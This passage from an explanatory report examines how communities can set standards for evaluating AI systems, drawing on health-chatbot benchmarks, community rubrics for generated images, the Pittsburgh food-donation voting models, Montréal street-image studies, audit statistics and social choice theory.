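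Three language models answered the questions. Twenty-three people, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated each answer on whether it was clear, helpful, apparently accurate, and complete without being too long. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a spoken reason for each rating. Two models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also rated the answers by the same criteria.

The automated ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones, at about 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between the two automated judges was about 0.40. Both judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people penalised missing information and subtle errors. The judges' average scores put the three models in broadly the same order as people's scores. But when raters chose the better of two answers, people favoured Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o's choices favoured Sarvam-M.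 An agency that relied on GPT-4o to choose between these two models could therefore buy the one that users like less. The researchers conclude that automated judges can help with a first sorting but cannot replace people.

Samiksha's design leaves out much of the health organisations' advice. They said a chatbot should first ask for missing details, because people often leave out important facts. But Samiksha tests one question and one answer at a time, so a chatbot that replied with a sensible question would probably lose marks for completeness. The organisations also wanted a reassuring tone, no premature diagnosis and attention to a user's family situation. None of the four criteria explicitly covers these, although a rater could consider them under helpfulness.

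The organisations' disagreements disappeared too. One favoured reassuring and perhaps slightly optimistic answers that sent people to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Health workers tended to prefer short answers, and patients longer ones. Because Samiksha combines completeness and conciseness in one criterion, a rating of "somewhat" could mean too short to one rater and too long to another, and only the spoken reasons would show which.

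Raters found accuracy the hardest criterion to judge. They were aged 19 to 36 when they wrote the questions, and nearly all had been to university. None reported being a doctor, so a dangerous answer that sounded right could score well. The researchers recommend separate criteria for experts. A health service would also need to set a pass mark, because Samiksha shows which of three chatbots is best but not whether that chatbot is good enough to advise a pregnant woman.

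### Rubrics for canes and drums

Residents had more influence on the criteria in a study of AI-generated pictures. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) reports on hour-long online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects from its own culture. Facilitators showed 10 or 16 images of each object, or described them to those who couldn't see them, and asked whether each image could represent the object to the public. Participants then listed the most important criteria and explained them. A county could use much the same procedure with refusal letters.

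The researchers turned the answers into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, and a picture must meet all of them to pass. A picture of a guide cane, for example, must show a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and the stick must not look like a wooden walking stick. Participants explained that walking sticks are mostly for sighted people, so a picture that confuses the two leaves out part of blind people's lives.

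For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics without participants. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes by touch, required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to someone who can't see. Participants preferred pictures of notetakers with a braille keyboard, although ones with an ordinary keyboard are common, because they wanted to draw attention to tactile culture and the need for public investment in accessible technology. An AI model could not have worked out this preference from facts about notetakers alone, even if it knew all of them.

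Participants disagreed about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, so the researchers left the tape out of the rubric. They did the same with other highly contested criteria and acknowledged that this risks reproducing dominant views. They could instead have reported how many pictures showed the tape, without making it a condition for passing. People on either side could then have checked the result that mattered to them.

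When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched most participants' judgements for more than 80 per cent of the images. This match is less impressive because the team had built the rubrics from those same judgements. Participants had also disagreed with one another on a third of the images, so even a rubric that always matched the majority would often contradict some participants.

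The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the rubrics to 50 new images of each object. It agreed with a member of the research team on 78 to 88 per cent of them. No workshop participants judged these images, so the figures do not measure agreement with the community. The figures also overstate how well GPT-4o applied the rubrics, because most of the images were bad, as the last column of the table shows.

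| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o had rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

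For four of the six objects, rejecting every picture would have matched the researcher's judgments more often than GPT-4o did. A county can expect the same problem when it audits a system for rare errors. If 95 of 100 decisions are correct, an automated checker that approves all of them is right 95 per cent of the time but finds none of the errors.

GPT-4o was reliable on simple features, agreeing with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white. Agreement was 43 per cent on the shape of the boat's stern and 39 per cent on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern. Johnson and colleagues note that many of the criteria it judged badly were highly important to participants. A developer who kept only the criteria that a model could judge reliably might therefore drop the one for readable braille while keeping the one for a white cane. Current models are much stronger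 than GPT-4o and may do better, but someone would still have to compare their judgements with the community's.

### One rater for a community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses photographs collected by communities instead of a checklist. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States. Each had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen. Members of the first organisation, for instance, wanted pictures of blind people studying and working, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

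One designated leader from each organisation then gave AI-generated images an overall rating from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 images per organisation. The researchers trained a model on these ratings and tested it on new images that the same leader rated. They measured how closely the model's ranking of the images matched the leader's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores were 0.22 for the Kenyan blind organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan organisation for people of short stature and 0.50 for the American one. The same model without this training scored about zero.

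Even modest agreement was useful for filtering. The trained models let through 20 to 50 per cent of the images that leaders considered poor, compared with at least 95 per cent for the untrained model, but they also rejected 10 to 31 per cent of the good images. A perfect score may not be achievable, because when the leader of the Kenyan blind organisation rated images again, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the earlier ones.

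Rating whole images avoids the loss that comes from reducing a picture to ten questions, but it makes a low score harder to act on. A developer can see from a failed rubric item that the cane has no tip, but not from a score of 2 out of 5. Leaders had consulted their members before they began rating, and the researchers treated them as having authority to speak for the community, so the ratings would not show whether some members disliked the result. A county has no single organisation to speak for everyone whose claims it screens, so the rubric is probably the better model for it, provided the rubric reports contested criteria separately.

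What a test leaves out can also affect how developers build chatbots. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how popular benchmarks become de facto standards because developers compete for the best results, which bring them trust and customers. If Samiksha became popular in its present form, developers would have a reason to make chatbots give complete answers at once and little reason to make them ask questions first.

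### What an audit of 100 cases can settle

Someone who has chosen a measure still needs a threshold and an audit large enough to show whether a system meets it. Suppose a county checks 100 cases and finds 10 errors. Another 100 cases would probably give a different error rate. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of such audits. Here the interval runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent by the exact method. The county therefore cannot use this audit to distinguish a system that meets a 5 per cent limit from one that breaks a 15 per cent limit, the two limits proposed in Snohomish.

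The county also has to decide what to do when the result is uncertain. The table applies three possible rules to the same 10 errors.

| Rule | With a 5% limit | With a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system if the sample's error rate is above the limit | Suspend | Keep |
| Suspend it only if the whole interval is above the limit | Keep, barely | Keep |
| Keep it only if the whole interval is below the limit | Suspend | Suspend |

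The choice between 5 and 15 per cent matters only under the first rule. The second resolves doubt in favour of the system, and the third in favour of the people it is used on. Anyone who asks residents for a limit should therefore also ask them who should bear the risk of a small audit. Most people can answer that more easily than they can choose a percentage, and in this example the answer matters more.

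A larger audit would give a more precise estimate of the error rate. With 40 errors in 400 cases, the interval runs from about 7 to 13 per cent, so the system clearly breaks the lower limit and meets the higher one. Rates close to a limit need far more cases. If 14 per cent of cases in an audit were wrong, the county would have to check nearly 5,000 cases for the whole interval to fall below 15 per cent. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If 40 of the 400 cases concerned members of a minority and four of these contained errors, the interval for that group would run from about 3 to 24 per cent, which is too wide for the county to say whether the system treated them worse than everyone else.

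All of this assumes everyone agrees on what an error is. Suppose the 100 cases are benefit claims, and 40 of the claimants are entitled to the benefit. The program recommends refusing eight of these 40 and approving two of the 60 who are not entitled. Officials then correct six of the eight wrong refusals.

| What counts as an error | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong final decision, after officials' corrections | 4 of 100 claims | 4% |
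| A wrong recommendation by the program | 10 of 100 claims | 10% |
| A wrong recommendation to refuse, as a share of all recommendations to refuse | 8 of 66 | 12% |
| A wrong recommendation to refuse, as a share of people entitled to the benefit | 8 of 40 | 20% |

If the rates are taken at face value, the program meets a 5 per cent limit by the first definition and exceeds a 15 per cent limit by the last. A supplier would prefer the first, which credits the program with work that officials did. A claimant's adviser would prefer the last, because it shows that the program would have turned down one in five of the people it should help. A low limit with a generous definition can be easier to meet than a higher limit with a stricter definition, so residents need to choose the limit and the definition together.

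Somebody has to keep applying the consequence, the last of the six steps, after the researchers have left. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that workshop findings often end up in reports that can't be used to test the next version of a system. Its proposed "Participation Ledger" would link each community concern to a test that testers repeat after every update, much as software engineers rerun tests for bugs they have already fixed. For the wildfire app, testers would delete photos and search for them again each time the developer released a new version. With a similar aim, Mushkani treats the criteria that residents help write as records for holding a city to account, as well as training data.

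But a saved test can become outdated. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, glasses with a camera that made people feel watched even when it was not recording. A test of what happens to recorded data would have missed this, because people had begun to care about privacy in a different sense. A county would need to ask residents periodically whether its tests still cover what worries them.

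### Dignity and refusal

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, argue that audits concentrate on bias and neglect values that are hard to quantify. They accept three kinds of evidence that a system respects a value: numbers, working practices and signs that users can perceive. For dignity in a benefits office, the number might be how long claimants wait for an answer, the practice might be that an official speaks to each person before refusing a claim, and the sign might be a name and direct telephone number on every letter.

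An office could pass an audit on all three measures and still treat people with contempt. A man in the housing study walked out of a hospital in pain after three drug searches, and a short wait and a named contact would not have made up for them. The measures are still worth having because they rule out some kinds of bad treatment, but a county should not publish the result as a dignity score.

Another way to deal with such values is to let affected people judge particular cases. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which affected communities decide what counts as evidence and success, which could be a close study of a few people chosen for their differences. It also calls for tools that let people test a speech system with different voices, which would give developers no single number to maximise. In a benefits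 office, a panel of claimants could read ten complete case files a year and write down what was wrong with each, which can show how people are humiliated, though not how often.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, add that some effects are visible only when a system is in use. They describe a railway company that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. The rankings alone will not show whether busy managers simply pick the top applicants, so someone has to watch the managers work. Holmes and colleagues would list each concern with the evidence it needs, then use the list to decide which tests to run before the tool is introduced and what to observe afterwards. But three of their four sample questions are about the company's own staff, such as whether the tool shifts liability onto them, and none is about what it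 is like to be rejected. The method will include concerns about applicants' dignity only if the company asks applicants.

Refusing a system altogether is harder to fit into the values hierarchy than dignity, because every requirement assumes that someone will build the system. At the lecture where Van de Poel presented the hen house, an audience member asked whether people who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said that the approach did not cover it. Similarly, if a resident doesn't want a program to screen benefit claims, the hierarchy can only turn that objection into a requirement for a better program. Official categories for recording residents' views may also filter out the objection.

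Value dams, the rule that strong objections from even a few stakeholders can rule out an option, could in principle stop a whole system as well as a single feature. Holmes and colleagues also intend their work to inform decisions about whether to introduce or withdraw a tool. Neither helps unless the agency asks whether to reject the system before it signs a contract. It would have to offer "do not buy this" as an answer and announce beforehand how many objections, and from whom, would stop the purchase.

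## Models trained on residents' own judgements

Residents can judge specific cases, such as which of two food banks should get a delivery, instead of having their values put into words for a rubric or design requirement. A computer then works out how much each consideration counted in their choices. An agency can run the resulting model on cases that nobody has time to put to residents, such as every donation in a year or every street in a city. Learning from residents' judgements avoids losing content through paraphrase, but researchers still choose the cases, the features that describe them and the way to combine people's answers.

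### From choices to weights

Each person compares many pairs of cases, and a computer fits a model to that person's choices. When a real decision comes up, each person's model ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

In the simplest kind of model, an option's score is a weighted sum of its features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of model. The table shows how a model of an imaginary volunteer's judgements might score two organisations that could receive a food donation.

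| Feature | Weight | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate in the area | +0.05 per percentage point | 40%: +2.0 | 20%: +1.0 |
| Driving time | −0.05 per minute | 30 minutes: −1.5 | 12 minutes: −0.6 |
| Time since the last donation | +0.1 per week | 5 weeks: +0.5 | 1 week: +0.1 |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The gap between the scores gives the probability that the volunteer would choose A, where e is about 2.718:

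probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, the gap of 0.5 in the table gives 62 per cent, and a gap of 3 would give 95 per cent. In the model, people therefore choose more consistently in easy cases than in close ones.

In practice, researchers know a person's choices but not the weights, so a computer starts from a guess and adjusts the weights until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. Two people can want the same things and differ only in how strongly they want them. For example, if all three weights in the table were doubled, the volunteer would rank every pair of organisations the same way but would choose A 73 per cent of the time.

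A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "never send anyone on a drive of more than 40 minutes" unless the researchers add a feature for it. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that adding features works in principle, but somebody first has to know that the rule matters.

### A vote on every food donation

The best-known study of this kind, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers decided where donations went, and each dispatcher handled over 100 on a busy day. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The researchers spent a year working with the charity's staff, recipients, volunteers and donors to build an algorithm that would recommend where food should go.

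Each comparison showed two possible recipients, described by up to eight features: driving time, the organisation's size, the area's poverty rate, household income and access to fresh food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food. The researchers chose the features that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed.

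Participants spent an hour judging 40 to 50 random pairs while thinking aloud. In a later session, those who continued wrote their own scoring rule that gave points to each feature, and 13 people then judged another 50 to 100 pairs. Fifteen participants then compared the model fitted to their choices with the rule they had written, without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rule. On 50 new pairs, the fitted models predicted between 56 and 94 per cent of a participant's answers, compared with about half for guessing. Lee and colleagues also tried more complicated models, including neural networks, but the weighted sum was the most accurate.

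Nearly all participants thought the four groups should have different amounts of influence, so the researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One staff member's model counted as much as the models of five recipient organisations. Participants justified this by saying that staff run the service and know all of it. That reasoning makes sense for logistics but less for fairness, because the dispatchers' decisions had produced the uneven distribution that the charity wanted to correct.

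The researchers gave no vote to the people who eat the food, because these people generally knew nothing about how it reached them and the charity did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations, one of which was an animal shelter, represented them. Eight of the 23 people or couples who built models, including four of the six donors, left before the session in which participants checked their models, but the researchers still counted those models' votes.

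For each donation, every model ranked all the organisations that could take it. The researchers combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. In their example, one voter ranks three options a, b, c, and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with three points, although the first voter preferred a. The rule favours such compromises, and the 12 organisations at the top of the list often left out every group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices too. The dispatcher still made the decision, and also saw each group's average ranking of an organisation.

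Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018.

| Result | Dispatchers' decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 if all receive the same number of donations, 100 if one receives them all) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to a typical (median) organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
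| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without making the drives longer. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or did not take that type of food, but it could not show whether an organisation would have accepted the delivery or whether a volunteer would have agreed to make it.

The results also don't show how much the voting contributed. Choosing recipients at random would have been even more equal, with an inequality score of 32. Lee and colleagues attribute some of the dispatchers' unevenness to their tendency to remember organisations they had used recently. Almost any program that kept track of past donations would have helped with that. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values made a difference, but the study did not compare the 23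 models with a simple rule written by one designer.

Later analyses suggest that the details of the vote hardly mattered. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the food-rescue participants differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, not in their direction. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining people's preferences on this and two other datasets. All five did well because people largely agreed, and the methods' results differed only when the researchers selected participants who disagreed more. The Pittsburgh study is therefore a weak test of whether voting models can settle a real conflict, such as one between claimants and the office that pays them.

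Staff at the charity had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' individual models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as driving distance. Employees also found from their own models that some employees favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. The charity could have used these findings without letting any model vote.

### What the charity kept

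In 2019 Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next. No public report shows that the 23 models ever allocated real donations. 412 Food Rescue does use a later tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which ranks possible recipients for a dispatcher. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that offers the tool, says in *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024) that the tool's development began with research by Lee and a colleague.

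The tool screens out organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then gives priority to those that are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. The description mentions no individual models or voting. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the available data do not cover every area where the platform operates, although all the participants' models in the study had favoured poorer areas and those with less access to fresh food. It kept waiting time and distance, probably because they were already in the database.

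In *People Over Algorithms* (Ridge), the platform's director of partner success reports that deliveries have doubled since the launch for the quarter of sites with the fewest. This is encouraging, but sites picked for unusually low numbers would tend to improve somewhat anyway, and the post doesn't compare them with sites outside the scheme. If the scheme did cause most of the improvement, it did so using a ranking that involved far less participation than the original design.

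### Twelve people's view of 45,000 pictures

The Montréal project Street Review trained a model to score streets. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that 28 interviewees, recruited through community organisations, gave more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street inclusive or not. The researchers grouped these into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Inclusivity covers safety, acceptance, cultural representation and a sense of belonging, so a low inclusivity score does not show which of them is missing.

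Twelve people then rated pictures of streets, first alone and later in groups. Discussion led some to reinterpret a criterion or notice something new, and a group's rating was not simply the average of its members' ratings. A city would therefore have to decide whether to train a model on what people think at first or on what they conclude together.

The researchers trained a model on 120 rated images and used it to score 45,000. Each image received 28 scores: one per criterion for each of six self-identified groups of residents, plus four overall scores. On pictures of places held back from training, the predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers put all pictures of the same place in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not do well just by recognising a street from training. But the test was small, because there were only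 60 places in total.

A high score on this test shows that the model can imitate the 12 raters, but not that they represent the views of Montréal's residents. If each rater belonged to one of the six groups, each group's map was based on the judgements of two people on average, which a planner looking at 45,000 coloured dots could easily forget.

Pictures also leave out much of what affects how welcoming a street is. Mushkani notes that they don't reliably show harassment, policing or symbols of belonging. A street where the police often stop young men may look the same as one where they don't.

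The separate criteria are useful even with so few raters. Ratings for practicality and aesthetics were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), while inclusivity correlated at about 0.55 with both accessibility and aesthetics. In a single "good street" score, trees and clean façades could offset missing signs, a trade-off nobody in the study agreed to.

### Teaching an image generator what residents like

Planners also use AI to draw streets that have not been built. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal to adjust the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to local preferences. Over two years, workshops and interviews reduced 634 concepts to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants wrote 440 descriptions of public spaces for the generator to draw, and a language model wrote about 2,900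 more.

Eighteen people then compared pairs of pictures. For each pair they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, because rating all six had proved too tiring in trials. They moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. After cleaning, the data contained 37,710 comparisons, an average of almost 2,100 per person.

The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts a model to make preferred outputs more likely. It needs one winner per pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the three criteria, not across residents. If someone thought the left picture was safer and more comfortable but the right one more inclusive, the left picture won and their judgement about inclusivity was discarded. Inclusivity was probably at a further disadvantage because it drew the fewest definite preferences. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that this step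 reduced several values to one, although the project set out to respect a plurality of values.

The tuned model also did not consistently draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages, though participants had named all three when defining accessibility and inclusivity. It did draw clearer walkways and more seating. A majority can prefer the tuned model's picture on accessibility even if a wheelchair user could not enter the square in either picture.

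### Counting the answer "neither"

Twenty-five residents then compared pictures from the tuned and original models. They preferred the tuned model 700 times, the original 300 times and neither 1,100 times. The tuned model was therefore chosen in 70% of the comparisons where residents had a preference, but in a third of all comparisons. *LIVS* gives the total as 2,200, but these counts add up to 2,100, the figure in Mushkani's later work.

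| Treatment of the 1,100 neutral answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 700 of 1,000 | 70% prefer the tuned model |
| Keep them | 700 of 2,100 | 33% prefer the tuned model |
| Split them equally | 1,250 of 2,100 | 60% support the tuned model |
| Count them as accepting either model | 1,800 of 2,100 | 86% accept the tuned model |

A developer can reasonably use the 70 per cent figure to judge whether tuning improved the pictures. The 33 per cent figure is the one a city should use if it wants to tell residents that the tuned model reflects their values, because more than half the time people saw no reason to prefer it. Publishing all three counts is safest.

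Mushkani treats neutral answers as evidence that a comparison cannot settle the question. Neutral answers were more common when two pictures looked alike, when the description was vague, or when a criterion needed context that a picture cannot provide. Inclusivity and diversity received more of them than comfort did. If the pictures look alike, the tuning changed little and more training might help, but it will not help where a picture cannot show whether people would feel they belong.

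Neutral answers can also come from tiredness, so the platform recorded how long each one took. An agency would learn more by asking anyone who answers "neither" a follow-up question, with the options "both are good", "both are bad" and "I can't tell from a picture". It ought to redraw its plans if most people choose "both are bad", but could pick the cheaper option if most choose "both are good".

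### What a value register would forbid

Mushkani proposes that a city keep a value register, a public record that defines each criterion and marks it as fit for a benchmark, contested, or out of scope for the type of evidence, which in Montréal means pictures. The register also specifies which groups' results the city must publish separately, when it may combine scores, and how many neutral answers should trigger a review. The table illustrates the three statuses with invented assignments for Street Review.

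| Subject | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken pavements and manageable crossings | Fit for a benchmark | The city may set a minimum score and use it to rank streets for repair. |
| Whether people feel they belong | Contested | The city publishes each group's ratings and sets no single target in residents' name. |
| Harassment | Out of scope for pictures | The city may not cite the map as evidence that a street is free of it. |

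Some uses would be prohibited whatever the status of a criterion. Officials could not use street scores to make decisions about individuals, enforce rules or justify surveillance. They could not present generated pictures as evidence of public support, or show them instead of involving residents in a design. Officials may be tempted to use pictures in these ways because an attractive image of a finished square can look like a plan that everyone has accepted.

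Mushkani also wants reviewers to look for harms that preference scores miss. An image generator prompted for a safe street may add police officers. Some residents will find the scene safer and others will find it threatening, so the picture reflects one side of a disagreement that city officials may not have noticed. Reviewers would flag the picture before officials used it in a consultation.

A standing body of residents would maintain the register. It could change a criterion's status but could only recommend that the city pause a system. In Arnstein's terms, residents would have some power over the standards and an advisory role in enforcing them. The scheme consists of templates and an imagined street redesign, so it is not yet clear whether a city would accept such limits.

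Officials could also use the register to avoid inconvenient standards. A city that finds inclusivity expensive could keep calling it contested and never face a target. Publishing each group's scores would make this harder to hide, but the city would face no penalty. Contested criteria could still have minimum standards that all sides accept. Residents who disagree about what makes a square welcoming may all agree that people in wheelchairs should be able to enter it.

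### Fixed menus, changing answers and small panels

The title of Robertson and Salehi's *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) sums up an obvious objection to learning values from choices. In Pittsburgh, participants chose which of two organisations should get a donation. They could not split the donation or propose hiring a driver so that distance mattered less. The voting rule was also hard to question. One participant accepted it, saying, "I guess I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". Like the mothers who asked Arnstein's surveyors for playgrounds, the participants were choosing among options that others had thought of.

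Lee and colleagues can reply that the features came from interviews and that participants could write their own rules. They can also reply that some limited set of options is unavoidable when food is about to spoil and somebody must decide where it goes. These points defend the method well for routine choices within a service that people accept, but not where people reject the service itself.

People may also answer differently when they see the same question again. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a hard question nine times out of ten. Their answers on two occasions would agree only 82 per cent of the time, and even a perfect model could predict no more than 90 per cent of their answers. A probability model allows for this variation, but it works less well when people change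 their principles or when their answers depend on how the question is asked.

In Pittsburgh, one volunteer favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. A staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but favoured short drives when choosing between pairs, because the pairs brought daily operations to mind. The staff member kept the model fitted to the choices. Each staff model carried 15 of the 100 votes, so how the researchers put the question to this one person could have noticeably changed where food went.

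Lee and colleagues let people go back and forth between cases and rules until the two agree. This is a better guide to people's considered views than a single questionnaire. They also suggest that a model's accuracy might reveal careless participation, but it would be risky to exclude anyone on that basis. For one volunteer, the fitted model correctly predicted 56 per cent of the new answers, while the volunteer's own rule predicted 80 per cent, so the volunteer was fairly consistent by then and the model was wrong. Repeating a few pairs on another day would be a fairer check, because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones.

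Small panels are the hardest problem to fix with better software. In Montréal, 18 people provided all 37,710 comparisons. Another thousand from each would have improved the model of those 18 people without showing what other residents think. Large counts also make results look more certain than they are. Participants preferred the tuned model in 33 per cent of 2,100 answers, and Mushkani gives a margin of about two percentage points either side, which assumes the answers are independent. But they came from only 25 people, who gave about 84 each. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,100 answers would give as much information as about 226 independent ones, and the margin would be about six points.

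One reply is that panels can be small if people largely agree, as they did in Pittsburgh. But all the participants there already had a connection with the charity, and all but one were white, so their agreement does not show that the families who received the food would have agreed with them. Mushkani's reply is to recruit through organisations that work with different groups, publish each group's results separately and limit what officials may do with the map. These measures reduce the risks of using a small panel but do not make it representative. A city could test how much the choice of raters matters by asking 12 other residents to rate the same 120 pictures, training a second model on their answers and publishing both maps.

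## What the theory of collective choice says about combining values

Even if a county recruited a perfectly representative panel, gave its members all the time they needed and recorded every answer correctly, it would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many people's judgements into one result. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite results from the same answers, so the county may still not know what its residents want. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. Its best-known founders, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, disagreed about voting methods in eighteenth-century France.

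### Thirteen residents and three rules

Imagine that 13 residents have to choose among three ways for their county to decide benefit claims. Under H, a human decides every claim. Under R, a machine recommends a decision and a human makes it. Under A, the machine decides and a human hears appeals.

| Residents | Ranking | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | H, R, A | They want as much human judgement as possible. |
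| 4 | R, A, H | They think officials working without a machine are slow and inconsistent. |
| 4 | A, H, R | They expect officials to approve recommendations unread, which would leave nobody clearly responsible. |

The county compares the rules two at a time. H beats R by 9 votes to 4 and R beats A by 9 to 4, but A beats H by 8 to 5. Whichever rule the county adopts, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they can arise even when each voter's own ranking is consistent.

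A cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind. If the chair puts H against R first, H wins and then loses to A. Starting with R against A leads to H, and starting with A against H leads to R.

The Borda rule, which the Pittsburgh food-rescue study used, avoids the cycle. With two points for a first place and one for a second, H gets 14 points, R gets 13 and A gets 12. The rule guarantees a complete ranking, but it can override a majority. Here it ranks H above A, even though eight of the 13 residents prefer A to H. The result also depends on which options are on the list. If the county drops R because the supplier can't build it, A beats H by 8 to 5, although nobody has changed their view of either.

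Voters can take advantage of this too. The four residents who rank R first like H least, and H is winning. If three of them pretend to prefer A to R, A gets 15 points, H still has 14 and R falls to 10. A then wins, so the four get their second choice instead of their last. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that the scheme was meant for honest people.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these problems extend beyond these two methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that no rule based only on people's rankings can meet together if there are at least three options and at least two people.

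| Condition | What it requires | A practical rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings. | Majority voting that relies on everyone placing the options on one scale |
| Social ordering | The result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties but without cycles. | Majority votes on two options at a time |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, the result ranks it higher. | A legal right that holds even if everyone would vote to waive it |
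| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose preferences always prevail. | Consulting everybody and letting one official decide |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The result for two options depends only on how people rank those two. | Borda points |

The theorem means that a county cannot pick a rule in advance and be sure that it will meet all five conditions whatever residents want. It does not imply that every group will run into trouble. If 12 of the 13 residents had ranked H first, any of the voting methods above would have chosen it. The political scientist William Riker therefore goes too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an illusion. The county can still decide which failure would do the least damage. For a standard on benefit claims, a slight dependence on the list of options is probably more acceptable than a cycle, provided residents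 helped to write the list.

### Votes on linked questions

Residents often vote on reasons as well as conclusions, which creates a different problem. Suppose three residents consider a tool that screens claims. They all agree that the county should suspend it if and only if an error rate above 5 per cent is unacceptable and the tool exceeds that rate.

| | Errors above 5% are unacceptable | This tool exceeds 5% | Suspend it |
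|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second resident | Yes | No | No |
| Third resident | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for suspending the tool and then votes to keep it. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the problem to Kornhauser and Sager's work on the "doctrinal paradox" and the philosopher Philip Pettit's more general "discursive dilemma". Christian List and Pettit turned the problem into an impossibility theorem. It shows that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it must work for every combination of consistent judgements, give each person equal weight and treat each question in the same way.

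If the county votes only on the two reasons and derives the conclusion from the results, it will suspend the tool even though two out of three residents oppose suspension. If it asks only about suspension, it will keep the tool but won't know which reason the majority rejected. Whoever designs the ballot therefore in effect decides whether the tool is suspended. Snohomish's separate votes on human decisions and adverse outcomes carried the same risk.

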